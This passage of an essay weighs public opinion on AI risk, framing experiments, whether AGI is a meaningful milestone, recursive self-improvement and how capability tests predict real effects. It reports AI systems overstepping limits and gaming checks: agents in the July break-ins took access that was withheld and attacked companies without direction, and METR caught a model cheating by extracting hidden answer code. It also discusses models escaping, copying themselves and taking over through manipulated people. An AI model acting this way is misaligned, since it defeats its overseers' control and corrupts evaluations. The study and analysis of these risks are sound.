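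In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

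Participants then rated what AI might do. By Study 3, they separately rated whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Study 1 had combined capability and likelihood in one question, which asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and split the question, which makes their paper one of the few to measure beliefs about capability and consequences separately.

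The table gives the effects of reading about existential risk. A p-value is the chance of an effect at least that large if the headlines had made no difference, and researchers usually call an effect significant if the value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the adjusted values are a better test of significance.

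| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
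| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, though only one rise was significant. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

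The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 of a point and narrowly missed statistical significance. This deserves more attention than most null results because the distraction hypothesis predicts it. After reading about extinction, people might still think bias is likely but think it matters less. In Study 3, which was larger, the rating rose slightly. The two estimates are far enough apart that chance may not fully explain the difference. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas participants in Study 3 rated them all.

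Even so, any distraction must be small. The published effects and p-values for Study 3 imply that framing is unlikely to lower any of the three ratings of immediate harm by more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

### Worrying about everything at once

The participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away. Years of coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. The groups also read about different facts, so Scheufele and Tewksbury would say the experiments measured the effects of content more than the effects of framing.

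A bigger problem is that ratings don't make people choose between risks, as voting or donating does. Someone can give extinction, bias and unemployment nine out of ten each. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 also ranked the risks by impact, and those in Study 2 ranked them by likelihood too, but the main text of the article reports only ratings. Rankings would be a much better test of the article's claim that immediate harms persist "as top priorities".

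Oddly, participants also thought, on average, that the existential outcomes would have about as much impact as the immediate ones. It is hard to believe they thought human extinction was no worse than more misinformation, so they may have treated the top of the scale as simply "very bad". They rated existential risks clearly lower for capability and likelihood, which supports the finding that people think present harms are more probable, but doesn't show which risks they would rather a government worked on. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes draws the suitably modest conclusion that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

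Polls from 2023 show how much people's answers about AI can change when they have to choose between risks. In May, *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) reported a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity. The same year, the polling company YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. About 17 per cent picked AI, compared with 55 per cent for nuclear war and 38 per cent for climate change, according to Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation. The results are consistent, since a person can think AI is dangerous but that three other things are more dangerous. But a campaigner who saw only the 61 per cent figure would badly overestimate how much of the public's worry is about AI.

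### An hour at Harvard

A longer and more personal exposure can change people's views more. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

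The change was smaller than it sounds, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and about three in five people gave the same answer both times. People new to the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

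The audience was also unusually concerned about AI from the start. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. The study had no comparison group or follow-up survey, and Soares was one of its two authors. It included no questions about jobs, bias or misinformation, so it can't show whether the new worry displaced an old one.

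### What people say in their own words

Open questions come closer to measuring attention, because people have to think of the risk themselves. In 2025 Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found that 57 per cent of American adults rated AI's risks to society as high. Asked for their main reason, 27 per cent of this group said AI erodes human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18 per cent mentioned harm to accurate information, 17 per cent doubted people's ability to control AI, and 11 per cent feared crime and other misuse.

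Roughly one adult in ten gave an answer about control, and not all of these answers concerned rogue machines. One man quoted by Pew thought society would be too slow to regulate the technology.

The most common answer resembles the category that Allaham and colleagues found least often in the press, overreliance and loss of autonomy. If news coverage determined what people worry about, this worry should have ranked near the bottom. The comparison is rough because the news sample ended in 2024 and its categories differ from Pew's. But agenda-setting researchers have long thought that coverage has less influence on concerns about things people see for themselves. For example, a teacher who told Pew that children were losing their curiosity was probably drawing on experience rather than news coverage.

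*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by advocates who want to mobilize the public, reaches a similar conclusion from a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least. The paper suggests this is because people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with information they can't connect to their own lives.

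*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments that bear on whether distant risks fail to change people's politics mainly because they don't feel personal. An AI tool helped participants write stories about such risks in their own lives. The risks felt closer to these participants than to people who had read a standard story, but whether they then supported different policies depended on the domain.

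In a national American survey from 2023, people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some systems (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). The paper also cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

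The broadest study of what people want comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, made government or technology companies responsible, and applied nationally or internationally. Participants chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, a gap about four times as large as the gap for either of the other features. China was the only country where the preference for safety was not statistically significant.

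Before choosing, people read a balanced account of AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. Their preference for safety was almost the same in all three settings, which suggests that it did not depend much on the particular harm being considered. The setting did affect whom they trusted to make the rules. They favoured government over companies for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace.

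### When should a warning stick?

The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the best-known account of why some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he summarized studies that asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many characteristics, and found that two factors explained most of the differences:

- Dread: the hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal, and puts some people at risk for the benefit of others.
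- Unfamiliarity: the hazard is new, hard to observe and poorly understood, and its harm may come late.

Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths much more closely.

AI that escapes human control would presumably score high on both factors too, so its poor showing in the message test is puzzling. One explanation is that people dread a risk less when they doubt it will happen. People accepted that nuclear reactors existed and could melt down, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought an AI catastrophe comparatively unlikely.

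Slovic also argued that an accident matters partly as a signal. Nobody died in the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but people took it as a sign that the industry didn't understand its own technology, and the costs to the industry were enormous. By this reasoning, the Hugging Face attack could have a lasting effect on public opinion even though it did limited damage. Lundgren and Tallberg also compare AI to nuclear energy, and they expect views of AI regulation to respond to events. They found that the preference for safety was strongest among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. This fits Slovic's factors, but it is a correlation. People who already wanted strict rules may describe AI as unpredictable for that reason.

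The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman give reasons to expect framing to have a smaller effect. In experiments published in 2007 on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, they found that a frame's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. In later experiments, published in 2010, opposing messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one because the earlier one's effect had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it.

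Each of Hoes and Gilardi's groups read only one side. A newspaper reader in 2023 could find both the extinction statement and its critics in the same week, and Chong and Druckman's results suggest that the statement would have affected that reader less than someone in the laboratory. Their work also suggests that the newcomers at Harvard may have returned to their earlier views within weeks, unless the evening led them to think the arguments through. Slovic's account therefore implies a different course for public concern in the months after a break-in than Chong and Druckman's does. Concern should have stayed high after the headlines moved on if people took the attack as a signal about the technology, but faded with the next story if they treated it as one more message.

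### Did the July break-ins change public opinion?

Few polling questions can test this, because pollsters mostly did not ask about AI agents in the same words before and after July 2026.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll, ending on 20 September, in which 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but it was only three points above August's, which is within sampling error for a poll of 1,277 people. The August poll was also taken after the attack, so the increase doesn't measure a change from before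 the attack to after it.

Both questions are about AI in general, and people can become more afraid of agents without changing their overall view of AI. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but gave no earlier figure for comparison. Reuters and Ipsos found 61 per cent in 2023, but they asked a different question. By late September Americans had also heard that an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the risk of extinction and that the heads of AI companies wanted to slow down, so even a clear rise in concern would have had several possible causes.

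A longer series of polls suggests that politics affects how people respond to such news. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. If events alone drove concern, both groups should have moved. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap in September, when 53 per cent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, against 29 per cent of Republicans. President Trump had opposed slowing AI down, and his supporters may have adopted his view, but the polls don't show the cause.

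The polls are more informative about what people fear most. Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, and 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found the same order without forcing a choice. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Both surveys came two months after the best-publicized case of agents attacking a company with no human attacker behind them, and that story does not seem to have crowded out fear of misuse.

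People also still worry about losing work. KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, which suggests he was worried about losing control of AI as well.

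### Money, laws and expert time

Institutions may still be less able than individuals to attend to several risks at once. A legislature has limited time, and a regulator can't assign the same official to two investigations at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, finds that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that worrying about one risk distracts individuals from others, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

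*Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its subtitle. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, summarized an earlier version of the argument in *Did AGI write this paper* (2024). The argument is that people wrongly attribute human drives such as self-preservation to machines, and wrongly assume that superior calculation would bring unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. On this view, the resulting myth diverts resources and attention from the tangible risks of particular applications. It is also said to create a climate of fear that can lead to overregulation and put control of the digital economy in fewer hands.

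This argument differs politically from that of Gebru and her colleagues, who wanted companies to face more regulation. It also depends heavily on the premise that AGI is an illusion. If it is, any money spent preparing for it is wasted, and nobody needs to measure how much would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms. Someone who thinks the risk is real will want that measurement. Tech Policy Press's *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* argues more narrowly that AGI is too poorly defined to be a practical research agenda and distracts from better-defined goals, which could be true even if powerful AI is coming soon.

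*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down one version of the distraction argument, the charge that companies use talk of extinction to shift the conversation to the future. Critics have to show that companies are shifting the conversation, that talk of extinction causes the shift, and that present harms get less attention as a result. The paper describes the first step as doubtful, because companies' recent statements show much concern about immediate harms that could hurt their brands. Some distraction could still occur, according to the paper, if people discuss only abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

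Events in 2023 suggest that the two concerns can grow together. In October, Joy Buolamwini, co-author of *Gender Shades*, warned that prioritizing hypothetical harms would divert resources and legislators' attention. At the end of that month, President Biden signed an executive order that covered dangerous models along with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and she called it "quite comprehensive". Funders also kept supporting work on present harms. In August, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and $1.1 million to Gebru's DAIR Institute. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for such work.

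When President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, he ended its provisions on bias as well as those on dangerous models. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of AI hype, has said he was wrong about distraction. He thinks AI safety campaigners and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the August awards may reflect priorities from before the extinction statement. Funding for work on present harms could also have grown each year, but more slowly than funding for work on catastrophe. The clearest example of crowding out is the agenda agreed at Bletchley, which covered only frontier risk. The British hosts kept the focus narrow because other international bodies and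 national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. The issues left off the Bletchley agenda may therefore still have received attention elsewhere, though whether those bodies did enough is open to question.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The five harms they expected to be most severe over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Neither side of the 2023 debate would have chosen this list. The ratings show what experts worry about but not how they spend their time, which is harder to track than grants. A researcher who worries about false information may still spend the whole week testing models for dangerous capabilities because that is where the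 jobs are.

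## Is there a capability milestone at which large consequences begin?

Many people who promise or warn of a transformed world expect the change to begin when AI reaches a certain level of capability, usually AGI. If they are right, capability is the main thing to watch, because most of what matters would follow from reaching that level. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no single event will have such consequences, and that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and policymakers would have no reason to change their plans.

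Their model of a real milestone is the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt whether it had worked, and it had immediate effects, since it helped bring the Second World War to a quick end. They think AGI would have neither property. Their argument has four premises:

1. A milestone has to be observable and have immediate effects.
2. AI has large effects only through diffusion, its spread into everyday use along with the changes in work and institutions this requires, and diffusion takes decades.
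3. Capability isn't power. People decide what a capable system is in a position to change.
4. No definition of AGI gives a usable signal that large effects are about to begin.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their subtitle that no level of capability will lead to sudden effects. The difficulty of defining AGI can't establish that. If nobody can define AGI well enough to recognise it, people may miss a turning point, but one could still exist, and it would be more dangerous if it went unnoticed. The case against sudden effects has to rest on slow diffusion and on people's control over what AI can reach.

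### Three ways to define AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the many definitions of AGI into three types. The example of a definition based on a system's internals comes from a list compiled by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board.

| Definition by | Example | Why it fails as a signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact | OpenAI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | People can only confirm it after AI has spread through the economy |
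| Internals | Pennachin and Goertzel: a program that controls itself, with its own thoughts and feelings | Researchers can't observe these properties, and systems pass tests for them without having them |
| Behaviour | The forecasting site Metaculus: performance on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science | Developers can train for the test without making the system useful |

Meeting OpenAI's definition would matter most, but whether a system meets it depends as much on the world as on the system. For example, whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test can settle.

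People also disagree about whether a given model is AGI. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people were picturing different kinds of work, some much closer to being automated than others.

### The AGI clause

For years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on someone being able to tell when AGI had arrived. OpenAI said in 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. A declaration of AGI would therefore have had very large implications for at least one business, Microsoft, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it would have none for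 businesses.

OpenAI's public definition of AGI is too vague for a contract. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion, the maximum profits due to its earliest investors. This defined a capability milestone by a financial consequence, which depends on prices and competitors as well as on what the systems can do. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* (2025) reports that many people pointed out at the time that the clause also gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early.

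In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run to 2032 and include models built after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel confirmed AGI.

The milestone seems to have disappeared from the contract on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same new terms. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Neither statement mentions AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Quartz (2026) explained that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

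Fixed dates and a cap are much easier to enforce than a judgment that AGI has been reached, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the term can't guide action. But that may not be why the companies changed the contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might break the old agreement.

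### How fast can a general agent spread?

Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change the economy because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and governments had to adapt the law. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 per cent, and it transformed the economy because it lasted for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the rivalry between the United States and China, arguing that a lead of a few months in building models hardly matters if diffusion takes decades.

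A general agent might need fewer of these changes. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors before they gained much from them, but an agent can use the websites, forms and inboxes that people already use. Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, raised a related possibility with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). If developers trained AI on code, games and simulations, the skills might carry over to messier tasks, and companies would then not have to collect separate data for every job.

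Narayanan expected that AI would have to do much of its learning inside real organisations, where mistakes are expensive. He agreed that evidence of good transfer from games or simulations would count against this view. He also agreed that it would count against his view if a general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights, and worked well enough for him to want it.

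OpenClaw comes close to that assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2025 description of what agents do is now out of date. They wrote that agents like o3 could only handle tasks where errors had minor consequences, and that nobody had released a useful travel-booking agent. Less than a year later, thousands of people were letting OpenClaw manage their email and calendars, and in July OpenAI's agents moved through other companies' systems for days without direction.

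Their distinction between capability and reliability has held up better. Prompt injection was one of the barriers Narayanan listed in his conversation with Cotra, and OpenClaw's users accepted that danger without solving it. Most were individuals who could choose to risk their own passwords. An electricity supplier or a hospital must answer to customers, insurers and regulators, so a general agent could reach some users in days and others much later.

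### Harms that need only one user

Cotra thought that she and Narayanan were "almost flipping between existential and universal quantifiers", meaning claims about at least one case and claims about every case. Narayanan was asking when AI would have changed every job, which depends on the most cautious adopters. Cotra was asking where the first disaster might happen, and she expected harmful users to ignore the regulations and customs that slow everyone else down.

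The atomic bomb is an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor. It had immediate effects because one government used it, and no economy had to reorganise first. Slow diffusion gives good reason to doubt that AI will cause sudden mass unemployment, but little reason to doubt that it could be used in a sudden attack.

Narayanan preferred to discuss particular dangers. He thought the world was already badly prepared for pandemics, with or without AI. Cotra asked him to imagine a trial in which AI talked random high school students through making smallpox. He would rather screen the materials and check customers' identities than stop AI development, which he considered one of the least effective remedies. But he accepted that some kind of pause might be justified if the evidence was compelling and a pause would actually keep the capability from attackers, which it would not if anyone could download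 an equally good open model. Under those conditions, one particular capability could call for drastic action without anyone having to decide whether the system was AGI.

Narayanan was more optimistic about cybersecurity, because defenders can automate too. He said he would change his mind if the balance shifted towards attackers as AI improved. The attacks of 2026 don't show whether it has. Criminals using ARTEX stole personal data, but Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents by itself. Narayanan wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders to measure the balance. The American defence research agency DARPA ran one, the Cyber Grand Challenge, but as far as he knew nobody had repeated it since it ended in 2016.

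### Can people keep capable AI from becoming powerful?

Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. They think Dario Amodei of Anthropic mixes the two when he describes "powerful AI". His description includes skills, such as proving unsolved theorems, but also ordering materials and giving people directions, which a system can only do if someone lets it. In the billing example, the agent gained power when the supplier gave it a password.

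On this view, people can keep even a very capable AI as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to want oversight because deploying AI without it is bad for business, and they favor regulation where that incentive is too weak.

Competition may push firms the other way. A forum post, *AGI isn't just a technology*, makes the usual argument that people want agents because agents can actually do things, so they will keep turning tools into agents. Cotra described how this might leave chief executives in charge only in name, because a company that overruled its AI would lose to companies that didn't.

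Narayanan replied that "we're definitely headed for that world", though he expected it to take decades and wasn't sure it was dangerous. He compared it to how no company can now compete without the internet. The comparison leaves out part of Cotra's worry, since the internet doesn't choose a company's strategy. If no company can overrule its AI and stay competitive, people have very little real choice about how much power AI has, and they would need some collective rule to regain that choice.

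The July break-ins raise a different problem, because the agents gained access that OpenAI had tried to withhold. Narayanan had partly anticipated this when he told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, so that safety never relies on escape being difficult. Defences would then have to work after an escape. Hugging Face's did, but OpenAI was slow to notice the agents in its own network. Capability and power are still different, but an AI's power now depends on how well defenders do as well as on what people agree to give it.

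### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Cotra was most concerned about a future in which companies use AI almost entirely to build better AI. Outsiders would see little change for a few years, and then a lot at once. The barriers that slow AI adoption in a hospital are weaker inside an AI company, which faces little regulation and has staff who like new tools. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she doubted that such barriers would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed.

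Narayanan and Kapoor make their largest concession about AI that improves itself. They doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, because computing power, data from the real world and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas would all slow it down. But they admit that they could be wrong, that the result might include "some discontinuities in impact", and that the world needs early warning of it. That admission is hard to reconcile with their subtitle. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, since AGI could arrive long before self-improvement or long after it. They therefore allow for a milestone, but it is self-improvement rather than the AGI that companies have been promising.

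Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no increase in researchers or computing power. Their basic model has three quantities:

- A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given capability.
- Ȧ is the pace at which A improves.
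- C is the capability of AI systems.

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. An elasticity, ε, measures each effect as the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the pace of improvement, and the second is the feedback loop through AI. In most industries, the equivalent of the first term is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find.

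Suppose, for illustration, that the first term is 0.4 and a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable. If a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.8 per cent, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If it speeds up improvement by 1.4 per cent, the total is 1.1, and growth accelerates.

The model's tipping point is a threshold in the strength of feedback, not in the level of capability. AI could do all the research and still fall short of that threshold if new ideas became hard enough to find, or pass it while still needing human researchers. Progress could also accelerate for a while and then slow down, for instance if experiments ran short of computing power.

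Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of AI capability, to estimate how close AI progress is to accelerating by itself. They calculate that this would happen if each extra point on the index made AI research and development at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over five points, 9 per cent compounds to about 54 per cent, while 15 per cent would double productivity. The gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out acceleration soon. Two of the team, writing for METR (2026) in July, called the calibration "very loose" and said that none of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming.

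Evidence from the companies shows heavy use of AI more clearly than faster discovery. Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company's coding agent appeared, according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*. An OpenAI chart, which Willison reproduced in September, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. But in its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

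One explanation is that agents do the easy parts. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to an apple-picking robot, and note that several prominent observers see agents taking only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further percentage point took them about 16 hours of work, worth some $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about four points, but The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions so far.

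A company's own judgment can also rest on little evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to assess an earlier model, Opus 4.6, because the model had already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Narayanan wants similar openness. He told Cotra that his views would change substantially if internal company records showed AI systems leading teams and moving large sums of money. Cotra also wants to see such records, but the two disagree about what they would show.

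Even a self-sustaining acceleration might have little effect outside the laboratories at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. If only the narrow ones improved rapidly, Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about AI research but still right about jobs in the rest of the economy.

### Naming the milestone and the change

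Since Anthropic published its figures on code, "recursive self-improvement" has started to replace AGI as the milestone people discuss. Like AGI, the term is defined in different ways. METR found that some people use it for any case of AI helping to improve AI, some only when growth speeds up as a result, and some only when no people are involved.

In 2026 Toner proposed giving up "AGI" altogether. She compares it to a cloud. From a distance, people could point towards it without worrying about its shape, but today's best systems are inside it, past some definitions and far short of others. Serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still think it is at least a decade away. She advises anyone who expects a sudden change to name the milestone that would cause it, and explain why. She offers four:

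- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion;
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive job losses that nobody could reverse;
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore dispense with them;
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral status, which should radically change how people treat it.

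Each of these contains a causal claim that people can examine. Cunningham and colleagues' model casts doubt on the first, because full automation would not be enough if ideas became too hard to find. Toner's critics might disagree with her about the claim on jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect workers to move to tasks that AI can't yet do, but if AI were as adaptable as people, few such tasks might be left.

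Self-sufficient AI is a milestone that belongs to both the capability and consequence frames. In her January post, Cotra defines AI as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and eventually invent new technology, and people could test for each of these capabilities.

But passing every test would not be enough to make AI self-sufficient. If people still maintained the power stations by hand, an AI able to do the job might lose its electricity before it could build the robots it needed. The milestone therefore also depends on access and deployment, and someone has to decide to let AI run the power stations. That decision matters because a self-sufficient AI could cause human extinction, which is irreversible, without also destroying itself.

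Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She doesn't recommend waiting for it before taking precautions, because AI might take over while still relying on people it had manipulated or coerced. Self-sufficiency would also be much harder to observe than a nuclear explosion. She expects a period when people still do occasional jobs throughout the industry and nobody is sure whether the AI could manage without them.

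## How well do capability tests predict effects in the world?

Early warning of self-improving or self-sufficient AI will depend partly on capability tests. Past scores predict later scores fairly well. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent within a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that they were largely right. It is much harder to predict effects on people from a score, partly because a headline score does not show the choices made in producing it, which can change it severalfold.

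### One model, three time horizons

The twelve-hour record in the billing example resembles a time horizon, the measure METR uses to track AI agents. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It isn't how long the agent can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR gives an agent software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to show how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the chance is 50 per cent. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon would therefore fail about half of such twelve-hour tasks, a failure rate that an electricity supplier would be unlikely to accept.

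In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR's estimate of Sol's capabilities depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
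| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the test's reliable range |

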